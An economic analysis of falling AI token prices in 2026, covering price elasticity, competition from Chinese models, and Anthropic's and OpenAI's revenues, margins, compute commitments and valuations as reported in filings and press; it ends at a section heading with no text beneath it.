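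A lab loses less profit by cutting the number of tokens a job needs than by cutting its price by the same percentage, because using fewer tokens also lowers its serving costs. Suppose a job uses a million tokens, which the lab sells for $10 and produces for $4, making a profit of $6. If a better model needs half the tokens, the customer pays $5 and the profit is $3, so the lab must do twice as many jobs to earn the same. If the lab instead halves its price, the customer also pays $5, but the profit is only $1 and the lab needs six times as many jobs. A lab short of chips has another reason to prefer the more efficient model, because it can serve twice as many customers with the same hardware.

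### What firms actually paid

On 9 September, Kharazian of Ramp published the most widely repeated measure of the price fall. American businesses were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens, down 41 per cent from a peak of $1.15 in March. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's average had fallen 38 per cent since 1 August, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's 22 per cent, to 90 cents. Roytburg links an earlier peak in Anthropic's price to the launch of Fable 5 in March, but Anthropic released that model in June.

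An average of this kind is total spending divided by total tokens. It falls when a lab cuts its prices, but also when customers choose cheaper models or buy more of their input at the stored rate. Kharazian doesn't say how much each contributed.

The top models' share of tokens fell from 53 to 45 per cent. Even if every other model had been free, that shift alone would have lowered the average price by only about 15 per cent, less than the fall at either lab. The rest of the fall must come from lower prices, more use of stored input, or moves within each group, such as from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which costs half as much.

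Customers' choices probably explain most of Anthropic's 22 per cent, because the company did not cut its list prices in August and its price cut for stored input took effect only on 1 September. At OpenAI, customers were moving to Luna and Terra just as those models became cheaper, so the two effects are harder to separate.

Customers had begun moving to cheaper OpenAI models before the company cut its prices. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) reports that the number of OpenAI tokens used on Vercel, a web-hosting platform, nearly doubled between June and July, but their total value at published prices rose by only about 15 per cent, so the average published price per token must have fallen by about 40 per cent. OpenAI did not change any list prices until the end of July, but it had launched Terra, which it described as competitive with GPT-5.5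 at half the price.

Other measures put the fall at different times. YipitData, a company that sells market data, combined figures from OpenRouter and the large cloud platforms and found that prices fell by 39 per cent in the second half of 2025 and by only 6 per cent early in 2026. Ramp data cited in the spring put the average at about $2.50, which can't be the same measure as an index that peaked at $1.15. Prices clearly fell, but the 41 per cent figure depends on the starting month and on how Ramp counts stored input.

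### How much more a lab has to sell

After a price cut, a lab needs to sell more tokens to bring in the same revenue:

Volume needed to keep revenue = old price ÷ new price

Luna's 80 per cent cut requires five times the volume, and Terra's 20 per cent cut requires 1.25 times. Keeping the same profit takes more, because each extra token also costs money to produce:

Volume needed to keep profit = (old price − unit cost) ÷ (new price − unit cost)

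If a lab cuts its price from $10 to $8 and each unit costs $4 to serve, its profit per unit falls from $6 to $4, so it has to sell 1.5 times as much to make the same total profit. The table applies both formulas to a lab whose serving costs are 37 per cent of its original price, the average implied by Anthropic's expected gross margin of 63 per cent.

| Price cut | Volume needed to keep revenue | Volume needed to keep profit |
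|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 33% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | No volume is enough |

In the last row, the new price is below the serving cost, so every extra sale adds to the loss. OpenAI may have avoided this with Luna because the cost of serving it also fell. OpenAI reported that Sol had rewritten parts of the software that runs GPT-5.6, which helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent. It also reported that experiments run by Sol had made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If those two gains are separate and apply fully to Luna, they lower its serving cost by about 30 per cent. The new price would then cover that cost only if Luna's gross margin had been above 71 per cent before the price cut.

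That is possible, since DeepSeek reportedly earns a margin of 82.9 per cent on its API at even lower prices. But efficiency alone can't account for an 80 per cent price cut, so unless OpenAI had other large savings to pass on, it also gave up much of its margin. OpenAI cut Terra's price by only 20 per cent. If the cost of serving Terra fell by the same percentage, OpenAI would need only 1.25 times the volume to keep its profit.

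### Whether cheaper AI sells enough more

AI companies and their investors often reply that falling prices will increase use so much that sales keep growing. This argument is usually called the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. A lab's revenue will keep growing only if use grows faster than prices fall.

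Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Above one, a price cut raises revenue, and below one it lowers revenue. For large cuts, a common approach is to assume that the elasticity stays the same at every price:

New volume ÷ old volume = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from OpenRouter data. Comparing different models is unreliable because better ones cost more and attract more use. They therefore relied mainly on days when hosts of the same model changed their prices relative to one another, and measured how token use changed. Their preferred estimates were just above one. whoisnnamdi ran separate regressions on OpenRouter data and found an elasticity of almost exactly one, with price explaining only 18 per cent of the variation in a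 given model's use.

*State of AI* (2026) (not the publication of the same name), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, gives a much lower estimate. Across models, a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But the models also differ in quality, and a cheap one may have few users because it is weak. The comparison therefore doesn't show how use of a good model would change if its price fell.

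The next table applies the three estimates to Luna's 80 per cent cut, with 1.1 standing in for "just above one".

| Estimate | Elasticity | Volume after the cut | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | 0.06 | 1.1 times | 22% |
| whoisnnamdi | 1.0 | 5 times | 100% |
| Demirer and colleagues | 1.1 | 5.9 times | 117% |

Even on the most favourable estimate, OpenAI would earn only 17 per cent more revenue while serving almost six times as many tokens. A lab with a 63 per cent gross margin that cuts prices by 20 per cent needs a price elasticity of demand of about 1.7 to maintain its profit.

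Demirer and colleagues' estimate probably overstates how much total use grows when prices fall. When a customer switches to a cheaper host of the same model, that host's volume rises without adding to total use. The researchers therefore doubt that there is a market-wide Jevons effect in the short run. They also can't rule out that hosts change prices in response to demand, which would distort the estimate. Sellers of closed models hardly varied their prices, so nearly all the evidence concerns open ones. A bank that has built its software around Claude may respond to a price change quite differently from a developer choosing between two hosts of DeepSeek.

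Demand may respond more to price in the long run, because the estimates capture reactions within days, while firms need months to design products that only make sense when tokens are cheap. Willison moved one of his demonstration sites from a Google model to Luna on the day of the cut, but a company that wants AI to read every customer call has to build the system first. The rapid growth in use over 2026 doesn't prove that demand is highly elastic, since better models and the spread of agents would have increased use even at constant prices.

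Early customer data is mixed on whether increased use makes up for lower prices. Kharazian found that volume was still growing but might not grow enough to offset the lower prices. At 68 cents instead of $1.15, businesses have to use 1.7 times as many tokens to spend the same amount. On Vercel, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled, which more than offset its lower average price, though the launch of GPT-5.6 probably brought in much of that use. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026).

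A lab can also gain volume by taking customers from its competitors, but only until they respond. Suppose a lab with a 63 per cent gross margin cuts its price by 20 per cent and its competitor does nothing. If enough customers switch to the lab to make its elasticity of demand 2, its gross profit rises by 7 per cent. If the competitor makes the same cut, few customers have a reason to switch, and the elasticity might fall to 1. The lab's revenue would then be the same as before the cut, but it would serve 25 per cent more tokens and earn 15 per cent less gross profit.

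### China or each other

Several journalists blamed Chinese competition for the cuts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) presented the cheaper American models as an attempt to keep cost-conscious customers. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, cited Li Jianian, a Los Angeles entrepreneur who runs GLM-5.2 on his own server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70 per cent of his daily work.

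The size of the cuts to small models fits this explanation. Between July and November, the output price of OpenAI's smallest model fell by 92 per cent and that of Anthropic's by 90 per cent, while the flagships became only 20 per cent cheaper. Small models compete most directly with V4-Flash and similar Chinese products, and Friar pointed out in September that Luna cost less than some of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic also face American competition in small models. July's cut also put Luna's price below that of Google's cheapest Gemini model, and in November Meta launched a small model at the same basic price as Luna and Haiku.

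The two labs mostly reacted to each other when pricing their mid-range and top models. Anthropic gave up the Sonnet price increase less than two weeks after OpenAI's cuts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, at half its predecessor's price, about an hour after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, and a week later OpenAI cut its flagship to the same prices. OpenAI had the stronger reason to start a price war, because businesses on Ramp were more likely to pay for Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, and paid almost twice as much per token for them. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was wearing down.

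Kharazian also doubts that Chinese models caused the fall in prices, because only 3.6 per cent of all businesses on Ramp paid a platform that sells them. But that share could be low because labs cut their prices to keep customers from switching. A large customer can also use DeepSeek's price to negotiate a discount without switching. According to 陈, OpenAI pushed down what Anthropic could charge for Claude, while Chinese models lowered what customers expected to pay for AI in general.

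Chinese competition reached the more expensive models in the autumn. On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, the same price as OpenAI's Sol and a third less than K3. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 53 and cost five times as much per token. Anthropic cut Fable's price less than three weeks later. By then, however, the only model ahead of Kimi on the index was Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and cost 60 per cent less than Fable 5.1.

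## What the companies' accounts show

If cheap Chinese models were doing serious damage by the summer of 2026, the accounts for July to September should show slower sales or thinner margins. That was the first full quarter after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 appeared two weeks into it. Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October, gave results only to the end of June. The first amendment, *S-1/A-1*, added the third quarter a week later. The new figures are unaudited, but they are better evidence than leaks and surveys because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. OpenAI hasn't published accounts, so its figures come from documents for investors and from unnamed people who have seen them.

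### Anthropic's sales

The table combines quarterly figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) with Sacra's totals for longer periods. Readers can use these totals to work out the missing quarters. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
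| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 48% | 0.7 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 132% | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 144% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 47% | 5.4 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell by two-thirds in the third quarter of 2026, to 47 per cent. The company also added fewer dollars of revenue than in the second quarter, so its larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown. But 47 per cent is almost exactly the growth rate of late 2025, which makes the first half of 2026 look like the exception. If that rate continued, revenue would be more than four and a half times as large after a year.

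Anthropic's sales picked up again in October. The company calculates its annualised revenue as 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees plus 12 times a month of subscription fees. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts this figure at about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion a month earlier. Sacra's estimate for July was $65 billion, so Anthropic seems to have added more in October than in August and September together. One busy month can inflate the measure, and Anthropic warns in the filing that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

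Chinese competition is only one possible cause of the weak summer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames a run of Opus models that users disliked, problems with Fable's data-retention rules, OpenAI's impressive Astra model and perhaps a seasonal dip. Astra can't explain much of the summer's weakness, since OpenAI released it only in September. GPT-5.6, which had been on general sale since July, is a more plausible cause.

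If Anthropic had added as much revenue in the third quarter as in the second, its third-quarter revenue would have been $1.4 billion higher. The rough estimate from OpenRouter's token counts is that Chinese models cost the American labs about $2 billion a year, or $500 million a quarter. Even if Anthropic had borne all of that loss, the loss would account for only about a third of the shortfall. The estimate leaves out work that customers moved elsewhere, such as to downloaded models.

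### What lower prices cost Anthropic

The most direct evidence in the filing is Anthropic's estimate that cheaper new models and discounts in customers' contracts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, thinks competitors' price cuts may explain the reduction.

Without those reductions, and with the same usage, Anthropic's revenue for the quarter would have been about $17.6 billion, so they lowered it by $600 million, or 3.4 per cent. They explain little of the slowdown, because without them the quarter's growth would have been 52 per cent instead of 47, still far below 144 per cent.

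The price reductions matter more for profit. Lower prices don't reduce serving costs, so nearly all of the $600 million came out of profit. That amount is slightly larger than Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter, $567 million. It overstates the lost profit if lower prices brought in work that customers would otherwise have taken elsewhere.

Anthropic doesn't divide the $600 million between Chinese and American competition, and it may not be able to, since a customer asking for a discount can cite both DeepSeek's price and OpenAI's. Anthropic also received commitments in return for some of the discounts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has been offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

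The figure also leaves out work that customers moved to cheaper models. If a firm sends its routine tasks to V4-Pro, Anthropic sells fewer tokens but hasn't cut a price. The same is true when a firm switches from Fable to Sonnet. These losses appear only as slower growth in usage revenue, which also includes new work from customers. Even after these losses, higher usage and new subscriptions added about $6 billion to Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

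Customers' choices seem to have lowered Anthropic's average price more than price cuts did, as Ramp's data also suggested. Anthropic's usage revenue was about $13.2 billion in the third quarter, so even if all the price cuts applied to usage, they reduced that revenue by little more than 4 per cent. The average price in Ramp's data fell by 22 per cent in just over a month, though those data cover a different period and set of customers.

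Lower prices will probably cost Anthropic more in the fourth quarter than in the third. Sonnet 5 was cheaper than its predecessor throughout the third quarter, but Opus became cheaper only in September and Fable's main prices fell in November.

### Why the margin fell

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable charges, fell from 19 per cent in the second quarter to 15 per cent in the third. Its adjusted profit rose slightly to $2.46 billion. Including the excluded costs, Anthropic made a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. Those costs included a $2.0 billion charitable charge for a programme that matches employees' donations.

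Anthropic attributes the lower margin mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented on short-term contracts, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts. Its total spending on compute and infrastructure rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third.

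Anthropic needed about $760 million more profit to keep its margin at 19 per cent. It would have had that if the short-term capacity had cost 15 per cent less, so its own explanation is plausible. But the price reductions were large enough to matter too. With the same usage and costs, the $600 million lost to them would have lifted the margin to about 17 per cent. Expensive computing and lower prices together probably reduced the margin by more than it actually fell, with growth elsewhere in the business offsetting part of the reduction.

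The short-term rentals are also evidence that Anthropic had more demand for computing than its existing chips could meet. A company that was losing customers faster than it gained them would have little reason to pay extra for capacity at short notice. But Anthropic uses a lot of its computing for research, so the rentals don't prove that customers wanted all of the added capacity.

The quarter's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion. About $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's estimated value rose, the value of what it owed these investors rose too. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, though Anthropic didn't pay out the money. The net loss therefore has almost nothing to do with competition. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first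 nine months of the year.

### Existing customers

Net revenue retention measures how much a company's existing customers have increased or reduced their spending:

Net revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now ÷ what they paid a year ago

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid earlier. Customers who have left count as paying nothing, and new customers are excluded. At 100 per cent, increases in spending exactly replace the losses. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's figure at 140 to 170 per cent. The S-1 gives about 900 per cent, which means that a group of customers who had paid Anthropic $1 million now paid about $9 million.

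This rules out a large loss of customers over the year, but it is a poor test of what happened over the summer. A firm that increased its spending tenfold by June and then moved a tenth of its work to GLM-5.2 would still have a retention rate of 900 per cent in September. The average can also hide departures. Suppose ten customers each paid $1 a year ago. One has left, eight now pay $2 each and one pays $74. Together they pay $90, so retention is 900 per cent, although most of the growth came from one customer.

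Customers that paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September provided $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic had more than 11,900 such customers, up from just over 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them paid over $1 million, and about 250 paid over $10 million. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest of the revenue.

The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, though none provided more than a tenth. Their share seems to be falling. Sacra puts it at 21 per cent in the third quarter, which implies about 29 per cent in the first half. If it was also 29 per cent in the second quarter alone, the top five's spending rose from about $3.4 billion in that quarter to $3.6 billion in the third, while all other customers' spending rose by more than 60 per cent.

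This is a rough calculation from rounded shares, and the top five companies may have changed over the period. But it is the clearest sign in the accounts of the pattern Constantin's argument predicts, in which the biggest buyers cut back first because they gain the most from routers and from models they fine-tune themselves. These buyers may equally have moved work to OpenAI or reached their own limits on AI spending.

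Customers also leave for reasons unrelated to price. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic could also lose revenue by enforcing its rules. It estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months. The same share of third-quarter revenue would be $850 million to $1.2 billion, more than the price reductions cost.

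### The risks Anthropic lists

The S-1 contains 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. American companies list nearly everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning shows only that Anthropic and its lawyers thought a problem was possible. Some warnings include figures, which are more informative.

Anthropic warns investors that competition may force it to reduce its token prices. It also says that many customers can use less or leave with little or no notice, and that it expects its "revenue growth rate to decline over time". Lower prices and lost work are two of the steps in the July argument, but neither depends on where the competitor comes from.

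Anthropic's warnings about China are mostly political. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists geopolitical competition, limits on market access, data restrictions, export controls and cyber threats. Anthropic's one competitive concern is that stricter regulation in the West could let developers in less regulated countries innovate and grow faster. Sacra's own analysis is closer to Constantin's. Sacra cites Cursor's Composer and American hosts such as Fireworks, which offer Kimi K3 on machines in the United States without keeping customers' data. It expects such products to put pressure on both Claude Code and Anthropic's per-token sales.

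Signed contracts give Anthropic limited protection. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of purchases that Anthropic had yet to deliver, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is less than two and a half months of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

### Commitments of $895.4 billion

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Nearly all of them are for computing and infrastructure. One of the largest is about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not customers use the capacity.

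Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of the total in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It must pay another $378 billion before 2031, or about $116 billion a year. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar it spends on compute, it would then need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, nearly three times its third-quarter pace. It will need more if it signs further contracts.

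Fixed payments make profit more sensitive to lost sales. The example below starts with costs in roughly the same proportions as in Anthropic's adjusted third-quarter accounts, then assumes sales fall by 10 per cent.

| | Before | After, if compute can shrink with sales | After, if compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $90 | $90 |
| Compute | $58 | $52 | $58 |
| Other costs | $27 | $27 | $27 |
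| Profit | $15 | $11 | $5 |

A 10 per cent fall in sales would reduce the company's profit by a little over a quarter if it could cancel a tenth of its compute, and by two-thirds if it couldn't. Without that cancellation, a 15 per cent fall in sales would eliminate the profit.

This can happen even while sales grow. Suppose the company expects its revenue to grow from $100 to $170, and signs contracts for $100 of compute to meet the demand. With other costs of $40, it expects a profit of $30. If cheap models take some of the expected growth and revenue reaches only $140, the profit disappears even though sales rose by 40 per cent. The savings that Coinbase and Lindy reported could therefore hurt Anthropic's profit even if its revenue never falls.

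Losing work does Anthropic less harm while it is short of chips. In the third quarter it could have responded to a fall in demand by ending its most expensive short-term rentals, or by using the capacity for other customers. The long-term contracts are meant to replace those rentals with cheaper capacity. As they do, Anthropic's normal costs per token should fall, but it will have fewer costs it can cut quickly. It could still move spare chips to research, but that wouldn't bring in revenue to pay for them.

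The cost of serving customers was already a small part of Anthropic's spending. Kahn puts it at $2.4 billion for the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. That implies a gross margin of about 85 per cent, well above the 63 per cent that Anthropic reportedly expected for the full year, so the two figures probably don't count the same costs. If Kahn's figure is the better guide, Anthropic can cut prices further than the 63 per cent margin suggested before it sells at a loss, but it would also lose about 85 cents of gross profit for every dollar of revenue that customers take elsewhere.

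Anthropic is in little danger of running out of money soon. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion. That is about twice the payments due under these commitments in the following year.

### OpenAI's stalled sales

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the third quarter, after a period of slower growth, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits new models, more capable agents and aggressive price cuts. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic brought in about $27 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter, while Chinese models were spreading quickly among developers.

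OpenAI's losses were much heavier than Anthropic's. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Its adjusted margin improved from minus 150 to minus 109 per cent, so on that basis it lost $1.09 for each dollar of sales. The operating loss was $13.5 billion including $2.6 billion of stock-based pay.

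OpenAI's annualised revenue then stopped growing. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below the company's internal target, the Journal reported. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) attributes this largely to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes the model as at least part of the cause, and quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" some aspects of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

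GPT-6.2 can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released it in mid-November and revenue was already flat in October. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about $10 billion that month, so some customers may have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Google's new model, Neon, also took some business, but it came out only in late November.

OpenAI's own price cuts are another likely cause. After the cuts to Sol in September and Terra in late October, customers could buy about twice as many output tokens from those models for the same money. Landymore reports that insiders blamed customers for not spending more, but customers could have been using much more without spending more. That would also fit the estimates that put the price elasticity of demand close to one.

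Chinese models may have contributed to OpenAI's revenue shortfall by forcing some of the price cuts. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that consumers also spent less than OpenAI had expected. Most of them pay for ChatGPT through a subscription, so they have little to gain from a lower price per token. The reports don't break the shortfall down between consumers and businesses.

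The $50 billion figure is uncertain. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that when OpenAI gave it to investors in October, it was $20 billion lower than the figure from a month earlier. Customers are unlikely to have cut their spending that quickly, so the two figures probably came from different calculations. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion, or $40 billion over a year, is much closer to the lower figure.

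OpenAI is more exposed to disappointing sales than Anthropic. 박 puts OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion to the end of the decade, 15 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's commitments before 2031 are about five and a half times its annualised revenue. OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, but Forlini reports that it expected to use $45 billion in 2026. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

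### Sales through cloud companies

The two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, so their revenues aren't directly comparable. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents. American accounting rules allow both methods. Anthropic regards itself as the seller and the cloud company as a distributor, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the seller of its models on Azure.

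SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40 per cent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue came through cloud platforms. If the share was 40 per cent in the third quarter too, and Anthropic had counted only 20 cents of each of those dollars, its revenue would have been about $11.5 billion instead of $17.0 billion, only slightly more than OpenAI's. But Anthropic may keep a much larger share of these sales than OpenAI does. If it keeps 70 cents of each dollar, its revenue by OpenAI's method would have been about $14.9 billion.

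If Anthropic left the cloud companies' share out of its revenue, it would also leave it out of its costs, so its profit wouldn't change. Its margin would be higher, because the same profit would be divided by less revenue. An adjusted profit of $2.46 billion is 15 per cent of $17.0 billion in revenue, but 17 per cent of $14.9 billion.

The methods also affect how reported revenue changes when customers move. If a customer moves $1 of spending from Claude on Amazon's cloud to a Chinese model, Anthropic's reported revenue falls by the full dollar, even though Anthropic would have kept only part of it. If a customer stops spending $1 on OpenAI's models through Azure, OpenAI's reported revenue falls by only 20 cents. If that customer switches to buying the same tokens directly from OpenAI, OpenAI's reported revenue rises by 80 cents without any increase in use.

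## How sales become a valuation, and what investors paid

Investors bought Anthropic shares at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, seven weeks after the end of a quarter in which it made an operating loss. The July argument depends on whether Chinese models lowered the profits those investors expected Anthropic to make in later years.

### Revenue times a multiple

Investors often summarise a valuation like this:

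Valuation = annualised revenue × revenue multiple

Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was 20.5 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion. The multiple reflects investors' judgement of how fast a company will grow, how much of its revenue it will eventually keep as profit, and how risky it is.

PitchBook worked backwards from the $965 billion to see what investors must have expected. It assumed that shareholders want a return of 12 per cent a year, and that free cash flow grows by 3 per cent a year after 2030. On those assumptions:

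Value at the start of 2030 = free cash flow in 2030 ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Free cash flow of $120 billion gives a value of $1.33 trillion. An investor would pay about $897 billion for that in mid-2026, because that sum would grow to $1.33 trillion in three and a half years at 12 per cent a year. PitchBook concluded that a $965 billion valuation required free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. If Anthropic kept 30 to 35 per cent of its revenue as free cash flow, it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion that year, at least seven times its level in June 2026.

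The table uses the same method. It starts from revenue of $400 billion in 2030, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Value in mid-2026 | Multiple of $47 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $400bn revenue, 30% cash margin, 12% return | $897bn | 19.1 |
| Cash margin of 20% | $598bn | 12.7 |
| Revenue of $300bn | $673bn | 14.3 |
| Required return of 14% | $690bn | 14.7 |

If the margin falls from 30 to 20 per cent, Anthropic's value falls by a third, even with revenue growing to eight and a half times its May level. Anthropic would need revenue of $600 billion to make up the difference.

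Fairly small price cuts can reduce the margin that much. If volume and costs stayed the same, a 10 per cent price cut would lower revenue from $400 billion to $360 billion and free cash flow from $120 billion to $80 billion. Extra demand and lower taxes would offset some of the loss, but if the cut were permanent, the company's value to shareholders could still fall by far more than 10 per cent.

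PitchBook also estimated what Anthropic was worth in June under different assumptions about its gross margin.

| Case | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150–200bn | $180–290bn |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350bn | $550–875bn |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500bn | $1.15–1.65tn |

For these estimates, PitchBook subtracted all of Anthropic's spending on computing, including for research, so its gross margins are lower than those usually quoted. By that measure, Anthropic's accounts imply a margin of about 52 per cent in the second quarter and 42 per cent in the third. PitchBook had called the third quarter the real test of profitability, because Anthropic would start paying full price for the computing it rents from SpaceX. The margin fell but stayed within the base-case range. In November, investors still paid a price in the bull-case range.

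### Whether the best model keeps its premium

Investors disagree most about the long-run margin. Some expect models to become interchangeable and competition to push prices down towards the cost of serving them. Others expect customers to keep paying extra for the best model, and to stay with its maker once they have built their work around it.

The argument that models are interchangeable depends on how quickly competitors catch up. The Economist puts the best open-weight models only months behind the leaders, and any cloud company can sell them. Suppose a closed model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month in gross profit until an equally good, cheap model appears. The lab makes $3 billion if that takes eight months but loses $1 billion if it takes four, even though customers paid the full price the whole time. It then has to spend another $5 billion to regain the lead.

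Large customers also have other ways to cut their spending. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026; the amount is in Singapore dollars) reports that Meta, one of Anthropic's biggest customers, wanted to use Anthropic's models less as it developed its own. The article also cites a Capgemini study in which 59 per cent of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Open-weight models need not be Chinese. In early December, Forlini reported that Amazon had released its first open model, Ergo, to a good reception.

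Bosa's and Constantin's warnings about the valuations follow from this view. Some professional investors were cautious but didn't go as far. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found Anthropic's valuation "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). He mentioned the unknowns about its "moats", lasting advantages that stop competitors from taking a company's profits.

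The case for a lasting premium is that even a small improvement in expensive work can be worth a lot. If an engineer costs a firm $300,000 a year and gets 5 per cent more done with the best model than with the next best, the improvement is worth $15,000 a year, or $1,250 a month. That is close to the $1,500 at which Uber's monthly spending tiers start, so the firm could sensibly pay Anthropic's prices even if the next-best model were free. By the time a Chinese lab catches up with today's best model, the leader may have a better one. But if the improvement shrinks to 1 per cent, it is worth only $250 a month.

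Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford told Reuters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". His firm is an early Anthropic backer, so it gains if others agree. PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to last only six to 12 months but thinks switching costs last longer, because companies have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software. It doubts that open-weight models can match the integration and support that keep customers who spend more than $1 million a year. However, those customers also recover the cost of switching fastest.

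Even if the premium lasts, it may not stay with the same company. AsiaOne reported that in September OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of the business AI spending that Ramp tracked, and Fable for about 8 per cent. An investor in Anthropic has to believe both that the best model will stay profitable and that Anthropic will usually have it.

Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up its AI research, which Mowshowitz calls the core of its business plan. If each model helps its maker build the next one sooner, the leader's advantage could grow instead of fading. That would be the best argument against the theory that models are interchangeable. But in Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic also says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails, which suggests that it doesn't expect its current lead to be enough.

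Moonshot's prices give some support to both theories. Moonshot nearly quadrupled its output price when K3 came close to Fable, so even a Chinese open-weight lab could charge more for a better model. Three months later it sold a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, for a third less.

A valuation can reflect both theories, weighted by how likely investors think each is. Suppose an investor in June thought Anthropic was worth $1.4 trillion if the premium lasted and $235 billion if it didn't, the midpoints of PitchBook's bull and bear cases. A price of $965 billion would then imply a 63 per cent chance that the premium lasts. If that chance fell by ten percentage points, the value would fall by about $117 billion, or 12 per cent. An impressive Chinese release can therefore move share prices before any customers switch to it, because it can change investors' estimates of that chance.

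### How markets reacted to DeepSeek and Kimi K3

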